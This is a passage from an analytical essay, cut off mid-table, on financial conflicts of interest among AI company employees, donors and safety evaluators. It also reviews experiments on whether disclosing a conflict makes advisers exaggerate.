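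This is strong evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It doesn't show that outsiders are as worried as company staff, because Alexander gives no matching figure for staff. Nolan cites an earlier survey, from 2022, in which the typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. Those questions set no deadline, whereas Hubinger gave more than 10% for the next decade alone, so he is probably more worried than the typical researcher. He may know more, or worried people may be more likely to take jobs like his. Alexander's use of Hinton also needs to be qualified, because Hinton became independent of the big companies only when he quit Google in 2023.

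Alexander's other main argument is that company leaders held these views before they had companies. Amodei debated the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in 2013, when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to prevent such a race.

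What Amodei said in 2013 is very hard to explain as a way of selling Claude. That argument doesn't extend to every executive, though. As Hedley recalled it, Greg Brockman responded to the coalition idea by asking, "So how do we raise more money?" Someone can also hold a belief sincerely for years and still publicise it most when doing so is profitable. Money could even have made Amodei less worried in 2026 than he would have been as an academic.

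Alexander's evidence is stronger against a plot than against a bias in timing and emphasis. The calculation above depends on whether warnings raise the value of employees' shares. Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so researchers can now check whether the price tends to rise or fall after its staff issue a warning. They would need many warnings, because the price moves a lot for other reasons.

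### Should safety staff own shares?

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was moving from a major funder of AI safety research to a job helping to design Claude's character. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but acknowledged "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, arguing that someone who evaluates an AI system should not stand to lose huge sums by concluding that it is unsafe.

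Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could give much of it away, and he valued the freedom and security it would bring him and his family. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the question under review. He also worried that if safety researchers had to take a large pay cut to avoid the conflict, some would choose to work on making AI more powerful instead.

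Another Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity, thought his equity hardly affected him. He had never noticed it affecting him when he argued for something that would cost the company money, and he believed his friends and colleagues influenced him far more. A commenter replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. The Institute of Medicine's committee had said much the same about small gifts.

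Pledging shares to charity doesn't remove the conflict either. The same employee said that Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, up to half their equity. If the match is also in shares, a pledge of $1 million in stock is worth $4 million to the charity, and a 10% fall in the share price costs the charity $400,000. Someone who cares deeply about the charity could feel more pressure to protect the share price than someone who planned to spend the money on a house.

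Some people with a financial stake in AI labs say that their views go against it. Holden Karnofsky has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky 2024), he wrote that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of that equity if it had any effect. He had also said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. A pause would probably hurt both companies, so this is a fair example of a statement against his own interest. It is harder to tell whether milder policies would hurt them, and Karnofsky did not expect everyone to find his assurance convincing.

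Shares can make a person more or less credible, depending on what the person says. In the table, the listener starts out 30% confident in each claim. The reassurance figures come from the earlier example of a speaker who calls a safety problem nearly solved. The figure for a warning from someone without shares assumes that the person would give the warning 60% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false.

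| Claim | Belief after hearing it from someone without shares | Belief after hearing it from someone with shares |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is nearly solved | 63% | 36% |
| The company cannot control what it is building | 56% | 81%, or 39% if alarm sells the product |

Owning shares makes an employee's reassurances less credible, and it makes their warnings more credible if listeners don't think alarm is good for business. Many members of the public think it is, but colleagues are less likely to. One participant in the discussion about Carlsmith suggested that an employee with shares could be especially persuasive inside the company by telling colleagues that a precaution would cost everyone in the room money, including the speaker.

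Employees have to decide about their shares before they know which kind of statement they will need to make. The case for declining them is fairly strong for someone with Carlsmith's job, because the public will mostly want such a person to tell them whether Claude is safe. Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff the same total in cash, so that they would hold no shares but take no pay cut. Their salaries would still depend on the company, and so would their access to its models and their colleagues' goodwill, which Barnes thought did more than money to keep researchers quiet.

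## Evaluators and campaigners funded by AI shareholders

People who distrust what AI companies and their employees say about safety can turn to outside organisations. METR tests models and reviews companies' risk reports, SaferAI scores companies on their safety practices, and campaign groups publicly criticise companies they think are behaving badly. Most of these organisations rely on donations, and some of the biggest donors in the field were early investors in Anthropic. A donor who owns AI shares could influence an evaluator to soften its verdict, even if the AI company pays the evaluator nothing.

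### Moskovitz and Tuna's shares

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, also invested early in Anthropic, and he served as a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), which reproduces a *New York Times* article, reports that the couple moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from a sale. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

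The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, is the obvious candidate to hold the shares, but its available tax returns don't show whether it does. The latest one on ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* page covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer, and lists assets of $7.9 billion. The foundation is associated with other entities that make grants and investments, according to Good Ventures' *Governance* page, and any of them could hold the shares instead.

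Some websites, such as Longterm Wiki, put the stake at $500 million, but no known filing confirms this. If the figure is right and reflects Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, the couple gave away about 0.8% of the company. At the $1.5 trillion valuation at which Anthropic went public, 0.8% would be worth about $12 billion, or somewhat less after accounting for shares issued since March 2025. That could easily be more than everything Good Ventures owned in June 2024.

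Good Ventures' third director, Divesh Makan, is a partner at ICONIQ Capital, which led a $13 billion investment in Anthropic, according to Goldman Sachs' *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation* (2025). Makan was already a director in 2017, before Anthropic existed, so nobody appointed him to protect the investment. Still, all three directors have had some financial connection to Anthropic.

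Giving the shares away did not entirely remove the conflict, and neither do employees' pledges to charity. But Moskovitz did not sound like someone protecting an investment when he told the *Times* that Anthropic and its competitors "should slow down and stop racing". A group he funds could say the same in public without contradicting him.

### Coefficient Giving's grants

Good Ventures is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Tuna is president of Good Ventures and of several Coefficient bodies, according to tax filings compiled by Siviq.

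A 2026 blog post, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, estimates that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30 to 40% of all tracked funding. It later gives the same figure as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011. That total can't be right, since Good Ventures alone reported charitable disbursements of $377 million in the year to June 2024 and about $1.6 billion since 2013, but the AI safety figure may be roughly correct. Coefficient has acknowledged holding "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", as quoted in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient.

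The field became more dependent on Coefficient after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, another AI shareholder with a charitable arm, collapsed in 2022. FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic, and its estate later sold the stake for $884 million, Fortune (2025) reported.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives Redwood Research, which studies methods for controlling AI, as an example of dependence on one main donor. The post reports that Redwood had received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy over the years, and that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Charities often record a multi-year grant in the year they receive the promise, so the drop may partly reflect accounting. But a group with one main donor still has good reason to worry about what that donor thinks of it.

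Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic in January 2025. The post found no evidence that he has influenced Coefficient's grants since then. Karnofsky led work on a version of Anthropic's safety policy, published in February 2026, that requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But he noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

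The sums could be far larger than anything Coefficient has given. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is about 14 times Good Ventures' assets in 2024. Most of it may go to causes such as global health, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. In the meantime, a nonprofit that hopes for some of this money has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff.

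### METR's money and its other ties

METR told Transformer that it does not accept money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". This rule would allow gifts from other employees, but METR said it was much stricter in practice and had turned donations down. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, and its predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. AI companies have also given METR free model access and computing credits.

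METR's policy is stricter than what Anthropic has proposed for the industry. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had pitched to members of Congress. Under the draft, companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But every evaluator would know that the company could still hire a friendlier one the following year.

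Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators "shouldn’t hold equity in the company they’re evaluating". It names METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Accenture partners with Anthropic to bring Claude to its clients, so it can have a large stake in Anthropic's reputation even if it owns no shares.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with people from the labs. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants, which treat having lived with or dated the people being audited as a conflict.

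This is a fair criticism of calling METR an auditor. Refusing company money doesn't remove conflicts of interest that come from friendships, and METR still needs Anthropic's permission to see the evidence. An accountant who breaks with a client can look for another, but METR has few alternatives because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's risk reports

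Some of METR's reviews of Anthropic have been critical, which is some evidence that these ties have not captured it. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development as very low. In May METR (2026) wrote that, going only by the evidence in the report, "we would likely disagree with the report’s conclusion". It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model (Claude Opus 4.6) and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research.

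METR also criticised how Anthropic had surveyed its employees about their use of the model, and recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. The average from a handful of staff can be misleadingly reassuring, and a coarse scale can hide a rise from one report to the next.

METR published its November finding, that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, two weeks before the company sold shares to the public. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would probably have left the finding out, or at least waited. This weighs against the possible objection that METR does Anthropic little harm because it criticises the methods and then agrees with the conclusion.

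METR has never had to tell the public that an Anthropic model was too dangerous to release, so nobody knows whether it would. Comparing how METR treats different companies would be a more practical test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. According to METR's description on backlist, the companies could decide which of their private evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. Someone could remove the companies' names from the underlying evidence and ask other experts to judge it. If METR had been more lenient than those experts towards Anthropic, but not towards Google or Meta, that would be good evidence of favouritism.

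### From Tallinn's shares to SaferAI's scores

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, when the company raised $124 million. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he is an observer on Anthropic's board and the main funder of SaferAI, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. The post also reports that SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. These claims about SaferAI are allegations until its accounts or Tallinn's own records confirm them. If they are true, the money and the advice run like this:

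| Step | What happens | How influence could act |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Tallinn buys Anthropic shares | The more Anthropic is worth, the more he can give away |
| Whom to fund | Tallinn supports SaferAI | He could choose people who already think well of Anthropic |
| What to test | SaferAI picks 65 criteria, with an Anthropic researcher among its advisers | The criteria could favour things Anthropic already does, such as publishing detailed policies |
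| How to word the verdict | SaferAI scores 12 companies | It could round a score up, or emphasise the ranking over a poor score |

The influence of a donor's financial interests is hardest to detect in the choice of whom to fund. Tallinn would only have to find some applicants more sensible than others, as any donor does. He would not have to ask SaferAI for anything, and everyone there could be completely honest.

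The scores are evidence against influence over the wording. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. (Those figures show only two reductions, so either a score is missing or the count is wrong.) A rater trying to please an Anthropic shareholder would be unlikely to keep lowering the company's score, to about a third of the available marks.

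The scores are weaker evidence about the choice of criteria, because Anthropic has consistently ranked first. Customers choosing between companies care more about the ranking than the score, so a shareholder might not mind a low score if it was still the highest. But Anthropic may rank first because its practices are better. Researchers could check this by scoring the same companies on criteria chosen by people with no connection to any of them.

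Tallinn's money has not stopped everyone close to him from criticizing Anthropic. In November 2026, three leaders of the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded and which campaigns on the dangers of AI, publicly called the company unsafe.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

They did so by signing *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

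Readers can check parts of this statement. According to Constantin, the charge about safety pledges refers to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause development. This did weaken its policy, but Anthropic announced the change publicly, so "quietly" is unfair. The draft bill gives some support to the charge about lobbying. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and it would override some state AI laws. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected proposals it had been advocating since June. Whether a company is "safe" is a judgment, and the statement sets no standard for it.

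Some of the signatories would gain if the public distrusted Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and now runs River AI. George Hotz's company sells computers for running AI, and Joseph Jacks's fund invests in open-source start-ups, which could benefit if customers or legislators turned against closed models like Claude. Campaign groups such as PauseAI raise money from people alarmed about AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to xAI in 2023, for $1 a year and no shares. In 2024 he gave up his stake in Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models, after critics complained that it could profit from a California safety bill his centre's political arm was sponsoring.

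Thomas Wolf's interests are harder to assess. He co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's. But five weeks earlier Anthropic had said it was in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating Anthropic's models, and Wolf put that work at risk by signing. Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether he could judge it fairly, though a favourable verdict from a declared critic would also be more believable.

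Most of the other signatories are academics with no obvious financial stake, including the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Several are pure mathematicians, who know no more than other outsiders about how Anthropic operates. Their signatures show how widely people distrust the company, but add little evidence about whether it deserves that distrust.

### Who stayed silent

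Hendrycks has said that some groups agreed with the statement but did not sign because they feared losing funding or relationships. His claim is hard to check, since groups that kept quiet out of fear would have little reason to admit it. He also had an interest in making support for his statement look broader than the list of signatories. Anthropic's general reply to its critics, quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), is that the company wants "a race to the top on safety", which doesn't address whether its employees' money keeps anyone quiet.

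The list of signatories partly fits his account. In March, Transformer had suggested that PauseAI, the campaign group Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic stock. Leaders of all three signed. No signatory lists METR, SaferAI or Redwood Research as an affiliation.

But cause and effect could run the other way. Groups that think Anthropic is reckless may be unlikely to get its employees' money for that reason, and groups that might get the money may simply have a better opinion of the company. METR also had a good professional reason not to sign, because it was still investigating Anthropic's security incidents and signing would have meant announcing a verdict before finishing the work.

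The organiser, the Center for AI Safety, does not fit the fear theory well. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it received nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023, but it still attacked Anthropic. It may depend on that money less now. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, is not on the list either, yet he told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". He co-founded a firm that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, but he was not afraid to criticise one of them.

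An anonymous survey could show whether staff at safety groups decline to sign the statement out of fear or because they disagree with it. Suppose that half the staff privately agreed with it, regardless of who funded them, but that 20% were willing to sign at groups with no prospect of Anthropic-linked money and only 2% at groups that hoped for it. Equal private agreement would rule out the explanation that the silent groups think better of Anthropic. The survey would also have to ask people why they hadn't signed, since friendship and professional neutrality could produce the same gap as money.

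### What late disclosure cost Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies, according to Transformer. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of difficult new problems written by mathematicians. Epoch kept nearly all of them private so that companies could not train their models on the answers. At the time, the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. FrontierMath measures AI's capabilities, not its safety, but the case shows what can happen when an evaluator discloses its funding late.

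On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Around the same time, Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark in an updated version of its paper. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's support. OpenAI also turned out to have had access to most of the problems and solutions.

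Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that the institute had made a mistake. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch would hold some back for independent testing.

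There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the FrontierMath problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he personally believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April, it scored about 10%. The gap between the two scores had innocent explanations. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model in December, had probably used more computing power, and had used a different set of problems. Readers would have accepted these explanations more easily if they had not just learned of a secret funding agreement.

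Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians choose whether to write problems for OpenAI, and some might have refused. OpenAI's access to the answers would still have been a problem. Epoch could repair some of the damage by testing models on problems that OpenAI had never seen. A safety evaluator would find that harder, because much of its evidence may consist of interviews and internal records that nobody outside the company can examine again.

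## Experiments on advisers who disclose a conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict like Epoch AI's is disclosure. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it. But disclosure protects listeners only if they know how far to discount what they hear, and if speakers don't respond by exaggerating more. Since 2005, researchers have tested both conditions by paying volunteers to advise one another.

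### Coin jars and house prices

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published the best-known of these experiments in 2005, and Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned each to be an estimator or an adviser. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter shuffled the suggestions and handed one to each estimator.

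Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5 for a guess within 50 cents. One group of advisers were paid on the same scale, so they had no conflict. The other advisers earned more the further the estimator overshot, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. Some of their estimators saw a note disclosing this in large bold type under the advice, and the rest learned nothing about how the adviser was paid.

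| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4.00 and the average guess by $1.33. The share of the added exaggeration that estimators discounted was therefore:

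$$\frac{4.00 - 1.33}{4.00} \approx 67\%$$

Estimators would have had to discount the entire increase in their advisers' suggested figures to end up with guesses no higher than those of people who saw no disclosure. With disclosure, estimators earned about a fifth less and advisers about a quarter more, although both differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The increases in advisers' figures and in estimators' errors were statistically clearer.

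The jars held $18.16 on average, and the estimators who saw the disclosure were almost exactly right on average, because students generally undervalued the jars and the inflated advice happened to cancel this out. Their individual guesses were less accurate than those of estimators who saw no disclosure, apparently because they varied more. Cain recalculated the errors using what unbiased advisers thought the jars were worth, and disclosure still did harm. But the experiment is better evidence that disclosure made advisers exaggerate than that it pushed listeners further above the truth.

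Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 261 people, on something easier to estimate, the sale prices of four houses near the campus. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, so an adviser who exaggerated wildly risked losing the estimator's trust. Advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand, which made it hard to miss.

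Conflicted advisers suggested an average of $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Estimators' guesses rose from $221,209 without disclosure to $229,605 with it, so they discounted about 56% of the added exaggeration. This rise in guesses could easily be due to chance. Estimators also earned less with disclosure, 87 cents a round compared with $1.37 without it, and that difference probably wasn't due to chance.

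In both experiments, the researchers announced some of the true values along the way. This did not noticeably help estimators, though they may have needed more than a few rounds to learn how much to discount the advice.

### Why listeners discount too little

People's judgments drift towards a number they have just seen, even when they know it is worthless, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain describes a study in which he and Moore gave 112 students suggested answers to factual questions, such as 422 million or 141 million for the population of the United States, which was then 281 million. They warned some students that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that this person wanted them to answer too low, but the warnings made no detectable difference.

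Listeners may also take the disclosure itself as a sign of honesty. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser also had to say that the law required the disclosure. People can also discount advice too much. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, ran six experiments on advisers who gave good advice but had to disclose a conflict, and describe a "disclosure penalty" for them.

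Some people follow advice they don't trust. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018), disclosing a conflict lowered trust but also made people worry that rejecting the advice would look like an accusation. The researchers, who first described this pressure in 2013, found it in three hypothetical medical scenarios and a field experiment with money at stake. This pressure probably matters little to someone reading an AI executive's essay at home, because the executive will never know whether that reader was convinced. It could matter more to a journalist who needs another interview, or to an official whose agency depends on the company for access to its models.

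### Strategic exaggeration and moral licensing

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore proposed two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration. An adviser who wants the estimator to guess $24, and expects the estimator to subtract $4 because of the disclosure, will suggest $28. The other is moral licensing, in which the adviser feels less guilty about exaggerating because "the audience has been warned".

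The coin-jar experiment couldn't distinguish between these explanations, since both predict higher estimates from advisers who disclose. Strategic exaggeration depends on how the adviser expects listeners to react, so it should disappear if the adviser thinks they will ignore the disclosure. Moral licensing could happen even if no listener discounted the advice, because it depends on whether the adviser finds exaggeration more acceptable after a warning.

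Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, examined these mechanisms in two further experiments and presented both as ways disclosure can make advice more biased. Ismayilov and Potters (2013), in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, tried to separate them by measuring how advisers expected listeners to react. Their advisers did not expect disclosure to change listeners' behaviour much, and did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing. Deceptive advice and mistrust were both as frequent with disclosure as without it.

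This result is consistent with both explanations. If disclosure changed neither what advisers expected nor what they found acceptable, then under either explanation it should not have backfired, and it didn't. The result shows that an experimenter can disclose a conflict without triggering either mechanism, so disclosure does not always backfire.

Both explanations also assume that advisers know they are exaggerating. In the coin-jar experiment they mostly did. The values they suggested after disclosure were, on average, $7.10 higher than their private estimates. Advisers earned a bonus if their private estimates were accurate, but even these were slightly higher when they had a conflict ($16.79 or $16.95, against $15.62 without one). That difference could be chance, or some advisers may have begun to believe their own advice.

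Mackinger and Jonas (2012), in *How Do Incentives Lead to Deception in Advisor–Client Interactions?*, found that advisers given an incentive to recommend a particular option remembered information against it less well than advisers with no incentive did. Making them feel more accountable to the client increased the bias. An AI researcher whose shares had biased them in this way would not need disclosure to make exaggeration feel permissible, and disclosure would not remind them of anything they thought they were doing wrong.

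### Advisers who can refuse the conflict

In the coin-jar experiment, the advisers could not choose how they earned their money. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when they can. Estimators saw only nine of the 900 dots in a grid and had to guess how many of the 900 were filled in. Their advisers saw the whole grid and knew the answer. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within ten dots of the correct number.

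Sah and Loewenstein first ran a version with no choice, using 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh, and disclosure backfired again. Advisers could earn up to $10 if the estimator guessed too high. Their advice was on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 without it. Guesses were 100 dots too high with disclosure and 14 without it. Estimators who saw the disclosure reported trusting the advice less, yet on average they guessed higher than their advisers had suggested. They saw only nine dots, so those who distrusted the advice may have had little idea what to guess instead. Social pressure can't easily explain the result, since the pairs were anonymous and never met.

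In the next two experiments, advisers could choose between $5 for an accurate guess and $10 for a guess at least 100 dots too high. Before choosing, each adviser knew whether the estimator would learn about the choice. In the last experiment, some advisers could also decide whether to disclose their choice.

| | No disclosure | Mandatory disclosure | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **101 pairs from Pittsburgh** | | | |
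| Advisers who chose the conflict | 63% | 33% | not tested |
| Average exaggeration, in dots | 62 | 8 | not tested |
| Estimators within ten dots | 14% | 35% | not tested |
| **248 university alumni advising students** | | | |
| Advisers who chose the conflict | 39% | 16% | 24% |
| Average exaggeration, in dots | 57 | 23 | 32 |
| Estimators within ten dots | 30% | 51% | 52% |

Mandatory disclosure roughly halved the share of advisers who chose to have a conflict of interest, and it more than doubled the share of accurate guesses in the Pittsburgh experiment. In that experiment, advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average ($1.79) than those who accepted it ($3.33). Most of those who refused gave ethical reasons.

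Disclosure helped almost entirely by reducing the number of conflicted advisers. Among the alumni, advisers who chose the conflict exaggerated by 146 dots with mandatory disclosure and 144 without it. Their estimators discounted the advice by about 53 dots with mandatory disclosure and 54 without it, so those who learned of the conflict discounted no more than those who didn't. These averages are very uncertain because only 14 advisers chose the conflict when they had to disclose it, but they are not evidence that disclosure protects people from an adviser who keeps the conflict.

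Disclosure also did not backfire in these experiments. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that disclosing a conflict makes people feel licensed to exaggerate only when they could not have avoided the conflict. Someone who chose to profit from another person's mistake may find it harder to feel honest just because they disclosed it.

Sah and Loewenstein cite some evidence from outside the laboratory. After the District of Columbia required drug companies to disclose their marketing costs, the companies' spending there, including gifts to doctors, tended to fall between 2007 and 2010. Sah and Loewenstein also argue that disclosure is "self-calibrating", because a larger gift is both more tempting and more embarrassing to disclose.

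Later evidence suggests that the temptation to accept large payments can outweigh the embarrassment of having them disclosed. Since 2013 the US government has published nearly all payments from drug and device companies to doctors. Lexchin (2026), in *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*, reports that the proportion of doctors receiving such payments fell between 2014 and 2018. Annual payments fell for doctors who received less than $50,000, but stayed similar or rose for those who received more. Many AI employees hold shares worth far more than $50,000, so this evidence suggests that disclosure may not persuade them to give up their shares.

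### Norms, sanctions and competition

Sunita Sah later found that disclosure could reduce bias in settings where professional norms put the client first. Having to tell a patient about a payment may remind a doctor that the patient's welfare should come before it. This is nearly the opposite of licensing, in which advisers feel that disclosing a conflict has met their obligation.

Penalties can also help. A listener who knows about a conflict has more reason to suspect that a bad recommendation was deliberate, and an adviser who could lose money or clients as a result has a reason to be careful. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020), Cain and Banker acknowledge that feedback, sanctions or norms reduced the perverse effects of disclosure in some experiments. But they object that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that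 the adviser is lying on purpose. They argue that bias in medicine is often unintentional, so the fear of being caught lying will not deter a doctor who sincerely believes the advice.

This is a good objection, but it also applies to the coin-jar experiments, where disclosure backfired and advisers lied deliberately by suggesting higher figures than they believed. Cain has a professional interest in defending the finding he is known for, which is a reason to notice when he applies a standard to other people's experiments and not to his own.

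In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment and found that mandatory disclosure could make matters worse even when advisers had reputations to protect. They also concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers have to compete for clients. An estimator who finds out that one adviser exaggerates can go to another. AI companies compete for customers, but a citizen trying to judge whether AI is safe cannot switch to another source for the facts.

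### How well the findings have held up

The finding about advisers has held up fairly well. In 2019, Sah directly replicated the main experiment in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and advisers again inflated their estimates of house prices more when they had disclosed a conflict. As in the original experiment, disclosure had little or no effect on what listeners guessed or how much they discounted the advice. But when she combined the two experiments, disclosure left listeners financially worse off.

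Most of the successful replications involve the original researchers or people who have worked with them, although Deck and Tracy's is an exception. Ismayilov and Potters found no backfire. No meta-analysis seems to pool all the experiments on disclosure, so it is hard to say how often disclosure backfires. It is reasonable to expect some extra exaggeration from advisers who cannot avoid a conflict and face no penalty, but not the $4 that Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found with about 20 advisers in each group.

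The evidence for moral licensing is much weaker. Psychologists usually study it by having people do or recall something good and then giving them a chance to behave badly. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (Rotella, Jung and colleagues, 2025) pooled 115 such experiments with 21,770 participants. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people ordinarily differ from one another) in published experiments but only 0.02 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers and journals had been leaving out experiments that failed to find the effect.

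After Rotella and colleagues corrected for this, they found no licensing among people who weren't being watched. Among people who were explicitly watched, the corrected estimate was 0.51, but it was based on 11 results from 546 people and had a credible range of 0 to 0.79. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated one of the founding experiments online with 932 people. The prediction was that participants who had picked a Black or female candidate for one job would feel freer to prefer a white or male candidate for another. The study found almost no effect for race and an effect in the opposite direction for gender.

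These findings make strategic exaggeration the more likely explanation for the coin-jar results. The advisers in that experiment sat in cubicles and used codes instead of names, roughly the conditions under which Rotella and colleagues found no licensing. But the comparison is imperfect, because someone who picks a Black candidate has earned credit for a good deed, whereas an adviser who discloses a conflict may simply think it is fair to give biased advice to someone who has been warned. Advisers could think this even if the licensing effect of good deeds turned out to be a statistical artifact.

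In March 2026, Lexchin still listed moral licensing as one of two major mechanisms that make disclosure backfire. His case against relying on disclosure is strong even without moral licensing, because he also cites a review that found discrepancies between disclosed conflicts and recorded payments for about two-thirds of the authors it studied.

### An AI executive speaking to the public

In the experiments, disclosure tended to help listeners when advisers could avoid the conflict, when someone could punish them for exaggerating, or when they felt obliged to put the listener first. It tended to backfire when advisers could not avoid the conflict and could exaggerate without penalty. Cain and colleagues also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice.

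| Condition that makes disclosure more useful | Does it hold for an AI company's executive? |
|---|---|
| The speaker can avoid the conflict | Rarely for a founder, whose wealth is mostly company shares, but a new employee could ask for cash |
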